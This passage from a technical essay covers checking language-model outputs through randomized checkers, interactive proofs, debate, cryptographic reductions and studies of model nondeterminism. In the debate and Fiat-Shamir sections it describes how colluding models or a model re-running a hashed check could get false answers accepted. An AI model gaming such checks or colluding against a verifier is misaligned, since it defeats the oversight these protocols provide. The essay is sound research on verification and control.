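### Freivalds' test

A checker can be much faster if it may sometimes accept a wrong answer. Freivalds published a well-known example in the 1970s. Suppose a program asks a model for the product of two n × n matrices A and B, and the model returns C. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, with a fair coin for each entry, and tests whether

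```
A(Br) = Cr
```

If C is the correct product, the test always passes. If C is wrong, it fails with probability at least one half. For example:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     correct product = | 19  22 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |                       | 43  50 |         | 43  51 |
```

The model has returned 51 instead of 50. There are four equally likely choices of r:

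| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The general proof uses the difference D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. With all the coins fixed except the one for rⱼ, entry i of Dr equals t + d·rⱼ, where t does not depend on rⱼ. Since d is not zero, the two possible values of rⱼ give different results, so at most one of them is zero. The test therefore passes with probability at most one half.

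With 20 independent choices of r, a wrong matrix passes every test with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For n = 1000, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method needs a billion to compute the product. The arithmetic has to be exact, because rounding could make a correct product fail.

The probability here comes entirely from the checker's random choices, whereas the 0.90 in claim D was an assumption about the model's accuracy. The bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one chosen by an attacker. If the program asks again after each rejection, up to three attempts in all, the chance of ever accepting a wrong matrix is at most three in a million.

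The checker must choose r at random after the model has answered, or at least keep r hidden from the model until then. If the model could predict that r would always be (1, 0), the matrix with 51 would pass every time. A program that uses a fixed random seed, or puts the seed in the prompt, loses the guarantee.

### Program checkers and interactive proofs

Blum and Kannan generalised this idea in 1989. A *program checker* for a function f receives a program P, an input x and a number k, and may run P on other inputs too. It must meet two conditions:

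```
if P is correct on every input:   accept with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ
if P(x) ≠ f(x):                   reject with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ
```

One of their examples concerns networks. Two networks are *isomorphic* if renaming the nodes of one produces the other. Suppose P outputs that networks G and H are not isomorphic. The checker picks one at random, shuffles its node names, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G, without revealing which network it picked. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct P always answers yes when the checker picked G and no when it picked H. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled network contains no information about the choice, so P's answer matches it with probability one half. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a million.

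This test works even if P's answers depend on all the earlier rounds, because the checker tosses a new coin each time. Other program checkers rely on P being a fixed function. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, for example, test whether a program computes an additive function, one with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The checker picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks that the third result is the sum of the first two. A fixed function that is far from additive will often fail. But a model that receives all three questions in one conversation can give arbitrary answers to the first two and return their sum for the third, so it passes every time without computing any particular function. The guarantee therefore holds on the fixed-function reading of a model call but not on the any-response reading.

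*Interactive proofs*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, give the guarantee without this restriction. A *verifier*, which has limited time and makes random choices hidden from the prover, questions a *prover* with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement in the class under study. No prover has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false statement, even if it bases each answer on the whole conversation so far. The network test is an interactive proof. Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof.

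The honest prover in that theorem can need far more computing power than any real model has. For a large class of computations, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) gave protocols in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. Such protocols are called *doubly efficient*.

### Doubly-efficient debate

These protocols turn the steps of a computation into equations between polynomials, so they need an exact description of each step, which nobody has for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle that the computation can query, and has two models argue about the result.

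Suppose a company has 10,000 expense claims. A person could judge whether each one was a business expense, and a program would add up the approved amounts. Instead, model 1 writes down all 10,000 judgements with a running total, and model 2 marks one line as wrong. A person then judges only that claim and checks only that addition. If the line is wrong, model 2 wins. Otherwise, model 1 wins.

If the final total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, so an honest model 2 can always win by naming a wrong line. If every line is correct, model 1 wins whatever model 2 does. Honest models do about as much work as the original program, and the person checks one line out of 10,000.

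Unlike an interactive proof, a debate protects against a dishonest model only if the other model finds and reports the error. A false total is accepted if the two models cooperate, or if they are copies of the same system and overlook the same error. The soundness guarantee therefore does not cover every pair of responses.

Debate also relies on assumptions about the human-judgement oracle. In the example, each claim must have an answer that stays the same whenever someone asks and however the models present the claim. The models must be able to work out these answers, since model 1 fills in 10,000 of them and the person gives only one. The protocol establishes the total that the program would have reached with human answers, so if people tend to misjudge a certain kind of expense, the total will reflect that mistake.

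Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements that vary, where the oracle answers yes with some fixed probability. A single human answer then can't show that a line is wrong, so the models argue about probabilities and the judge takes repeated samples. This requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kδ. For example, if a result requires 1,000 separate judgements all to be yes, each with probability 0.999, it occurs with probability 0.37. If each probability is 0.998, this falls to 0.14. K can therefore be large, and the judge then has to estimate each disputed probability precisely. Estimating a probability to within δ can take about 1/δ² samples, so the number of human answers grows roughly with K².

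The samples must also be independent, even when the same question is repeated. A person asked the same question twice will probably remember the first answer and repeat it. The judge could ask many different people, but the oracle then represents a randomly chosen member of that group, and the models have to predict how often its members would say yes.

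## Oracles in cryptography: proofs that hold for any adversary or for an ideal function

The debate theorem holds for an idealised judge whose answers are independent. Cryptographers have argued since the 1990s about how much such a theorem is worth, because many of their proofs replace a real component with an idealised one. They also have many proofs that hold for every possible attacker. Both kinds of proof use the word *oracle* for a procedure that a party can call but cannot look inside.

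### A reduction with two games

Suppose the payment assistant sends its orders to the bank over the internet. The assistant and the bank share a secret 128-bit key k. The assistant attaches a 128-bit *tag* F(k, order) to each order, where F is a public function. The bank recomputes the tag and pays only if it matches. A thief wants the bank to accept an order that the assistant never issued.

Cryptographers define security with a *game*, a program that runs the attacker A and then checks whether A has won:

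```
Game 0:
    k := random key;   issued := { }
    (order, tag) := A()                    -- A may call Tag at most q times
    A wins if tag = F(k, order) and order is not in issued

Tag(order):   add order to issued;   return F(k, order)
```

The adversary A can use the oracle Tag to get tags for orders of its choice, because a real thief can send the assistant invoices. Resending an old order does not count as a win, so the theorem does not cover that attack, and the assistant should also number its orders.

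Game 1 is the same except that a random function R replaces F(k, ·). R gives each order an independent random tag. The proof compares the two games.

1. In Game 1, A wins with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The tag of a new order is independent of everything A has seen, so A can only guess.
2. Now build a *distinguisher* D. It receives a box that contains either F(k, ·) or R, and it runs A. Whenever A calls Tag, D passes the order to the box and returns the answer. When A finishes, D uses the box to check A's forgery, and outputs 1 if A has won.
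3. If the box contains F(k, ·), A is playing Game 0. If it contains R, A is playing Game 1. Let Adv(D) be the difference between D's chances of outputting 1 in the two cases. Then

```
Pr[A wins Game 0]  =  Pr[A wins Game 1] + Adv(D)  ≤  2⁻¹²⁸ + Adv(D)
```

D queries the box at most q + 1 times and runs for only slightly longer than A. Anyone who can forge tags can therefore also tell F from a random function. This kind of argument is called a *reduction* because it reduces the question of whether forging is hard to a question about F alone.

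D runs A the way a calling program uses its model, passing messages back and forth without relying on how A works. The inequality therefore holds for every A, even one with unlimited computing power. But such an attacker could find the key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which would bring Adv(D) close to one and make the inequality useless. To conclude that nobody can forge tags, one must also assume that attackers' computing power is limited and that telling F from R is hard within that limit.

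Claims A and B need no such assumptions, but the claim "the bank never accepts a forged order" does. It is false on the any-response reading, because the correct tag is one of the strings a model could return. A harmful string always exists here, so security depends on nobody being able to find it, whereas for claim A one harmful string was enough to show that the calling program had a fault.

### Abstract adversaries in EasyCrypt

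EasyCrypt, which Barthe and colleagues introduced in 2011, is a proof assistant for arguments of this kind. Its games are small programs with random choices, and the attacker is a procedure without a body. For the tag game, the declarations look roughly like this:

```
module type TagOracle = { proc tag(o : order) : code }.
module type Forger (O : TagOracle) = { proc forge() : order * code }.
```

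declare module A <: Forger {-Game}.
```

Any procedure with the type `Forger` can take the place of A. The restriction `{-Game}` means that A cannot read or write the game's variables, so it can't look up k or delete an order from `issued`. A wrapper around the oracle can limit the number of queries by counting calls and stopping answers after q of them, much as a monitor can stop the payment assistant before a fourth model call. In 2021, Barbosa and colleagues extended EasyCrypt so that an attacker's type can also limit its queries and running time.

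The main rule for comparing two games treats A as follows, where I is a relation between the variables of the two games:

```
at the start:   A's arguments and memory are equal in both games, and I holds
each oracle:    equal arguments give equal results, and I still holds afterwards
--------------------------------------------------------------------------------
at the end:     A's results and memory are equal in both games, and I holds
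```

The rule is sound because A's next step depends only on its own memory, its random choices and the oracle's answers. The proof of claim C used the same reasoning about the model.

EasyCrypt's attacker may keep its memory from one call to the next, which LLMbda does not allow its model to do. However, the attacker's memory must be equal in both games at the start of every call. The model service that stored a customer's balance violates this condition, because the program had sent it a different balance in each run.

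In EasyCrypt the unknown party calls known oracles, whereas the payment assistant is a known program that calls an unknown model. An agent whose model chooses which tools to run is closer to EasyCrypt's arrangement, with the tools as oracles. The real system must then satisfy the memory restriction. A model that can open a shell on the machine running the calling program might read the key from memory, and no theorem about A would apply to it.

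### The attack on HAWK

Reductions rely on the assumption that the underlying problem is hard, and in July 2026 an attack tested one such assumption. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key signs messages and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards institute NIST for schemes that resist quantum computers.

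HAWK's private key is a matrix B that describes a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose of B. Q gives the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them, but not their directions.

*HAWK*, the designers' specification (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), reduces forgery to the *one more shortest vector problem*, in which a solver receives Q and a supply of short lattice vectors and must find another short one. For up to 2⁶⁴ signatures, the reduction turns any forger into a solver with at least half the forger's success probability, but it needs longer random salts than HAWK uses.

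At HAWK's key sizes, though, anyone can solve the problem, because the vector (1, 0) counts as short. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on forgers. Bos and colleagues write that their choice of parameters "makes our reduction vacuous", but that they know no practical way to turn such vectors into forgeries. They could have avoided this with larger keys, but instead based their confidence in the design on the reduction and their confidence in the key sizes on experiments with known attacks. Pulles, one of the designers, likewise writes in a set of slides that the reduction "shows sound design" despite leading to a trivial problem.

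Recovering the private key is a different problem, in which the attacker is given Q and must find any matrix B′ with B′\*B′ = Q. HAWK's designers estimated the difficulty of this problem from the best attack they knew. A May 2026 post in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on NIST's mailing list, quoted the institute as wanting a better understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions".

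Two months later, Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, published a faster way to recover the key. The entries of HAWK's matrices are polynomials in a number ζ with ζⁿ = −1. Replacing ζ by −ζ throughout is a symmetry of these polynomials, which they call τ. The attack looks for the matrix

```
V  =  B⁻¹ τ(B)
```

The attacker doesn't know B, so they can't compute V from this formula, but V also satisfies linear equations whose coefficients depend only on Q. The integer solutions form an n-dimensional lattice, with half the dimension of HAWK's own, and V is one of its n + 2 shortest vectors. This lattice is so close to an ordinary cubic grid that a known method can find all of these shortest vectors by repeatedly solving the shortest vector problem in n/2 + 1 dimensions.

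The last step, from V to a working key, builds on van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*. They had shown that key recovery would become much easier for anyone who knew one more symmetry of the lattice, at a time when nobody knew how to find one. Straznickas and Weis compare the costs as follows, with cost measured in elementary logic operations:

| Version | Size of the shortest vector problems, before and after | Cost of finding the key, before and after |
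|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ → at most 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2²⁸⁸ → at most 2¹⁸² |

They also recovered two private keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target. Each recovery took a few hours on one server. Attacking the larger versions remains impractical, and the computation required still grows exponentially with the key size. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its strength, which would remove much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

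The reduction is still correct and turns forgers into solvers of the one-more problem. But the estimate of how hard it is to find the key was wrong, and a computer-checked proof of the reduction would not have revealed this. A similar but smaller failure occurred in 2024, when Luo and colleagues published a symmetry that made the original one-more problem trivial. The original theorem was true, but it had reduced forgery to an easy problem. The designers then changed the problem so that answers obtained from the symmetry no longer count.

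*Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) shows that HAWK's specification makes a false claim about some further security properties. The games that define these properties let the attacker register its own public key, and HAWK's verifier checks almost nothing about such keys. A program that calls a language model can fail in the same way when it receives a malformed response, even if a proof covers every well-formed one.

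### The random oracle model

HAWK's reduction also chooses some of the hash function's outputs, which is impossible with a real hash function. A *hash function* H turns a text of any length into a short string that looks random. To sign a message M, HAWK picks a random salt, computes h = H(M, salt), and uses the private key to find a short vector w that matches h. The reduction has to produce signatures without the private key, so it first takes a short vector w from its supply, then works out which h would match it, and sets H(M, salt) to that value. An attacker can't notice, because it is very unlikely to have guessed the salt and asked for the hash value earlier.

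Nobody can do this with SHAKE256, the hash function that HAWK uses, because its values are fixed. The reduction works in the *random oracle model*, which Bellare and Rogaway set out explicitly in 1993. In this model all parties, including the attacker, get their hash values from one random function:

```
H(x):   if x is not in the table:   table[x] := random 256-bit string
        return table[x]
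```

A reduction that simulates H for the attacker receives every query the attacker makes and can choose the answers, as long as they look random. Many proofs of widely used schemes depend on these two abilities. In the deployed scheme, a public hash function replaces the table.

This replacement differs from the one in the tag example. There, A didn't know the key and could only see F's outputs, so swapping F for a random function changed A's chances by no more than Adv(D). A hash function has no secret key, so anyone can run its code, compare the results, and easily tell it from a random function. Bellare and Rogaway warned that a proof in their model does not guarantee that an implementation is secure. Still, many cryptographers believed that such a proof at least ruled out flaws in a scheme's structure, so any attack would have to exploit a weakness of the particular hash function.

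### A signature scheme that fails with every hash function

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that this belief is false by constructing a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every hash function that could replace the oracle.

They start with a family of hash functions f_s, where s is a seed that the implementer picks at random and publishes. They take any secure signature scheme and add a trapdoor, which reads the message m as if it were a seed:

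```
sign(key, m):    if H(m) = f_m(m):   return key
                 otherwise:          return an ordinary signature of m
```

The signer reveals its private key when asked to sign a message m for which H(m) = f_m(m). If H is a random oracle, this equality holds for a given m with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so an attacker who tries q messages gets the key this way with probability at most q/2²⁵⁶. Unless that happens, the scheme works like the original. But if the implementer uses f_s as H, the attacker can ask for a signature on the message s, and the signer reveals the key because H(s) = f_s(s).

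This scheme fails only with one hash family, and the implementer could choose another. In the second step, Canetti and colleagues therefore number all possible hash programs. A message has the form (i, s), and the trapdoor tests whether H and program i with seed s give the same result on that message. The attacker sends the number of the program the implementer chose, along with the public seed. This still leaves a problem, because the signer must be able to run any program on the list, and no single polynomial bounds all their running times.

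In the third step, the attacker runs the program and must include in the message a short proof that the two values are equal. The signer only checks the proof, which Micali's proof system makes quick even when the computation was long. With a random oracle, the two values are almost never equal and false proofs are infeasible to find, so the scheme is secure. With any real hash function, the two values are equal and the attacker can prove it.

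The attack works because a real hash function has a short description that someone can write into a message, while a random function has none. It doesn't use any weakness of the hash function.

Nobody would deploy a signature scheme with such a trapdoor, and Canetti and colleagues say that their result does not show that any published scheme is insecure. They disagreed about its implications and wrote separate conclusions. Canetti calls the model a bad abstraction, because breaking every implementation of a scheme need not make the hard problem behind its random-oracle proof any easier, which defeats the purpose of the reduction. Goldreich accepts the model as a sanity check, since a scheme that is insecure even with a random oracle should be rejected. Halevi would like a theory that explains why the method has apparently worked so well in practice, and he considers the possibility that the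 successful schemes share some feature that nobody has identified yet.

### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir proofs

For years the known counterexamples were schemes designed to fail. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found one in a standard kind of proof system. It concerns the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, a 1986 method for turning an interactive proof into one the prover can produce alone. It replaces the verifier's random questions with hashes of everything the prover has written so far.

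In Freivalds' test, for example, the checker must pick its random columns after the model returns the matrix C. Fiat–Shamir would instead compute the columns as H(A, B, C), so every change to C also changes the columns. The model can then run the test itself and keep changing C until a wrong matrix passes. With 20 columns, this may take only about a million attempts. A safe version needs many more columns, such as 128, even if H is a random oracle.

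The attack works however many tests the verifier makes. It targets a proof system based on the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in which a prover shows that a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, produces a certain output. Here is the idea in a simplified form. The prover claims that a circuit outputs (0, 0) on a private input w. If the real output is (a, b), the verifier picks a random number r from a very large range and checks only that

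```
(1 − r)·a + r·b = 0
```

Unless a and b are both zero, at most one value of r satisfies this equation, so a false claim almost never passes. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, r is the hash of a fingerprint of w, which the prover sends first. The attacker writes a circuit that computes this fingerprint from w, hashes it to get the same r, and outputs (r, r − 1). These two numbers can't both be zero, so the claim is false. But

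```
(1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1) = 0
```

and the verifier accepts. With a random oracle this attack is impossible, because no circuit can contain a random oracle. With a real hash function, the attacker simply builds the function into the circuit.

The attack works only if the attacker can choose the circuit and the proof system allows circuits large enough to compute the hash function. The interactive version of the protocol remains sound, and the attack doesn't break any hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for every circuit and every desired output, someone can write another circuit that computes the same function and has an accepted proof of that output. An auditor who checks only what a circuit computes would therefore miss the problem.

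Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements* (2025), discusses the attack as a reason to distrust ideal models, which can "make us confident in schemes that are totally insecure". Bruce Schneier replies in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result is exciting in theory, but he does not expect practical attacks because the situation is still "highly contrived". His reply is convincing where a trusted party wrote the circuit, but less so where the prover supplies both the program and the proof that it ran correctly, as a model that writes its own code might. Choosing a hash function that takes more sequential steps than the proof system allows in its circuits blocks this attack, but it doesn't turn the random-oracle proof into a proof about the real hash function.

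### Theorems that change with the oracle

Complexity theorists had learned a similar lesson earlier. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that if all programs can also query an oracle, the two classes are equal for one choice of oracle and different for another.

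The oracle that makes P and NP equal solves every problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so with it both classes consist of exactly these problems. The other oracle contains a hidden set of strings, and a program has to find out whether the set includes a string of length n. Checking a proposed string takes one query, but finding one can take about 2ⁿ. An argument that works unchanged with every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, because it would have to give the same answer for both oracles.

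A result that holds with a random oracle can also fail without one. In 1994, Chang and colleagues showed that the counterpart of Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs is false with probability one if all parties can query a random oracle. Shamir's proof turns each step of a computation into equations, but an oracle query has no inner steps to convert.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

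For a calling program, the two kinds of theorem look like this:

```
P(O) holds for every oracle O                        →   P(M) holds for the model M in use
P(O) holds with probability 1 for a random oracle O  →   P(M) may still be false
```

A theorem proved for every oracle still holds when a deployed model replaces the oracle, because the model is one of the cases the theorem covers. This requires that the model have no other access to the system. A theorem proved for a random oracle can fail for a set of functions that has probability zero. The functions that programs can compute form such a set, because there are only countably many programs. The theorem could therefore fail for every function that people can actually run.

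The tag example shows what further argument would be enough to transfer a result from an idealised model to a real one. Suppose a calling program succeeds with probability 0.957 when the idealised model answers its calls. If the probability with the real model differed by more than δ, the calling program, together with a check for success, would distinguish the two models with an advantage greater than δ. So it is enough to show that no program of this size can achieve that advantage. Cryptographers have reason to believe this for F with a secret key, since decades of attempts to distinguish it from its idealisation have failed. For a language model, a very simple program may be able to tell the two apart. If the idealised model gives independent answers, for example, the program can send the same prompt twice and compare the answers.

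Designers try to make hash functions look random, and users abandon those that don't. Finding a scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with a real hash function required a trapdoor or a specially written circuit. By contrast, nobody trains language models to give independent answers to repeated prompts. Without that independence, the payment assistant's ordinary retry loop is enough to make claim D false.

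The comparison with an attacker fits better, because a proof against every attacker covers a malicious model as well as a careless one. But the comparison fails at the hardness assumption. Cryptographers estimate hardness from the best known algorithms, and a capable model may find a better one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview did this for HAWK, finding an attack that human experts had missed in two years of review. The model had occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert on lattices, and the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

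If the payment assistant relies on signatures to stop its own model from forging orders, the model is the attacker in the theorem, and the theorem assumes a limit on what that model can compute. Claim A doesn't need this assumption, because the check compares the amount with 500 and involves no secret. Even a model that could forge any signature couldn't make the assistant pay 600.

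## Measurements of deployed models: are repeated calls identical, independent and stateless?

A program can test several assumptions about a model by sending the same prompt twice and comparing the answers. Under the fixed-function reading, the answers must be equal. Under the distribution reading, they can differ, but the probabilities must stay the same, repeated calls must be independent, and nothing may carry over from one conversation to another. Claims A and B hold even if all of these assumptions are false, but C and D each depend on some of them.

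### Temperature zero and the order of addition

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then uses these probabilities to draw a token at random. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so identical prompts should get identical answers.

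*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

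The differences come from rounding. In computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. The batch size partly determines the order in which the server's *kernels*, the small programs that run on the graphics processor (GPU), add numbers. In a large batch, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial results. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference in rounding can determine which one is selected, and every later token depends on that choice.

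The server computes a function f(p, B), where p is the prompt and B is the rest of the batch. The answers look random to the calling program because it does not choose or observe B. This apparent randomness is often attributed to cores finishing in a random order, but Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

*Batch-invariant* kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

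Two studies measured how server load changes a model's output across many prompts. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, changed the answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). The text changes more often than the final answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes running 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost no tokens matched at the same position.

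### Which tokens vary

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, 50 times per configuration, while changing the other requests in the batch. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere. The probabilities varied noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9, but hardly at all near 0 or 1.

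A model with only two possible tokens shows why. If d is the difference between their logits, the first token has probability

```
p  =  1 / (1 + e^(−d))          with slope   p(1 − p)
```

Raising d by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but 0.99 only to 0.991. Rounding therefore matters most when the probability is near 0.5. The payment assistant will probably read 40 under any load if an invoice clearly shows 40 as the amount due, but if the invoice lists both a net and a gross amount, the load may determine which one the assistant pays.

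Fu and colleagues used exam questions in English, one number format and one GPU at a time. They stopped comparing runs at the first token that differed. Large services spread a model over several GPUs, which may add more variation.

### Serving software that repeats its answers

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give an exact definition of a deterministic service. Take any two requests, in any two executions of the server:

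```
if    the model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state are the same
then  one request's outputs are a beginning of the other's, or equal to them
```

The outputs include every bit of the logits, and the sampler state includes the random seed. The property compares two runs, and two finite runs are enough to refute it. It doesn't require good answers, since an engine that always returns the same meaningless token satisfies it.

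Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, in two configurations each. They varied the batch, the way the server divides a long prompt, and the reuse of stored intermediate results. They also compared text the model had generated with the same text supplied as a prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed all 784 comparisons. The fourth passed only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated text and prompt text. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons of every kind. Batch invariance alone is therefore too weak to support the fixed-function reading.

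Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and has a machine-checked proof in two parts. The first part shows that scheduling and storage never change the inputs to a request's computation, and the second shows that the kernels then perform the same operations in the same order. The proof assumes that the GPU, its compiler and the translation between the two parts are correct. For the attention kernels, it also assumes that certain values stay finite, which Vosti doesn't check while running. The guarantee ends when the operator changes the hardware or the configuration.

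Other systems make output deterministic with less slowdown. LLM-42 generates a few dozen tokens in ordinary batches and then replays them in a pass of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the replay, and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results, because rounding errors in them could affect later tokens. Users receive only tokens that have passed the replay. In a test with eleven simultaneous requests, one of which had to be deterministic, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the speed for all eleven from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 reached 911.

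Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, instead fixes the values the server uses to select its kernels. When tuned to the load, it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, while the built-in deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the standard kernels and pad the batches to fixed shapes, which wastes computation when few requests arrive.

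Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, oppose determinism as a default because a model that looks safe when it gives one fixed answer per prompt may still produce dangerous answers in some fraction of random samples, and a single answer can't reveal that fraction. This is a good argument against testing only at temperature zero, but a weaker one against batch-invariant kernels, which remove the rounding noise without changing the sampling. A program that sends a fresh random seed with each call to a deterministic engine still gets varied answers from the same distribution. Garby and colleagues' equivalence between a random model and a random choice of function describes this arrangement closely.

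Customers of a hosted model may not have these controls. OpenAI offers a seed, but according to Joshi and colleagues it promises only "mostly consistent" results. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that version 1.0 of its Python library, from August 2026, removed the temperature parameter from the methods for sending messages. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature as unsupported for that model. Liu's calculus λ_A assumes temperature zero, which a program can't request in either case.

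### Changes behind an unchanged name

A figure such as the 0.90 in claim D describes the model that somebody measured. The provider may later replace that model, compress it or change its hidden instructions without changing the *endpoint* (the address and model name that programs use).

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over neighbouring groups of 24 responses:

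```
S  =  average over tokens of  | mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after |
```

They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This happened 37 times, on 29 endpoints at 7 providers, or 0.86 times per endpoint per year. The rate differed greatly between providers. Fireworks had 9 changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. All but three changes affected *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, so public parameters do not guarantee a stable service.

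Nobody confirmed the individual changes. Two providers declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Two others didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't measure whether answers got better or worse. Because the thresholds were strict, it may have missed smaller changes. It also works only where the provider returns probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned them. A dishonest provider could recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it with the old model.

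In a controlled test, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, and their method could detect even a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead frames the problem as testing whether the model's parameters have changed. The output distribution matters more for claim D, because a new kernel can change the responses without changing the parameters.

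### Errors that recur

Engineers asked whether errors are independent long before language models existed. A majority vote among separately written versions of a program should outperform any single version if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this condition in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version ran on a million random inputs. Most versions were correct on more than 99.9% of them. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

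The teams need not have copied from each other for this to happen. Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. The same reasoning applies to model calls. Let e(q) be the probability that one call answers question q wrongly, and suppose that two calls are fully independent once the question is fixed. For a randomly chosen question,

```
P(both wrong)  =  average of e(q)²  =  (average of e(q))²  +  variance of e(q)
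```

The two errors are therefore independent across a set of tasks only if every question is equally hard, even though fresh random numbers make repeated calls independent for a given prompt.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, at three temperatures. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3.3 70B was right 80.5% of the time, but on 16% of the questions it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten. If every question had carried the same 19.5% risk of error, the model would have been wrong that often on only about three questions in a million. Asking this model again would therefore seldom have corrected an error.

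At the same temperature, the smaller Llama 3 8B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 1% of the questions, although it was right only 43% of the time. The amount of correlation depends heavily on the model. Pinhanez and colleagues tested models of up to about 80 billion parameters and recorded only the chosen letter, so we can infer little from their figures about the strongest current models or about longer tasks. They avoided commercial services because a hidden cache could return a stored answer and make the model look more consistent than it is.

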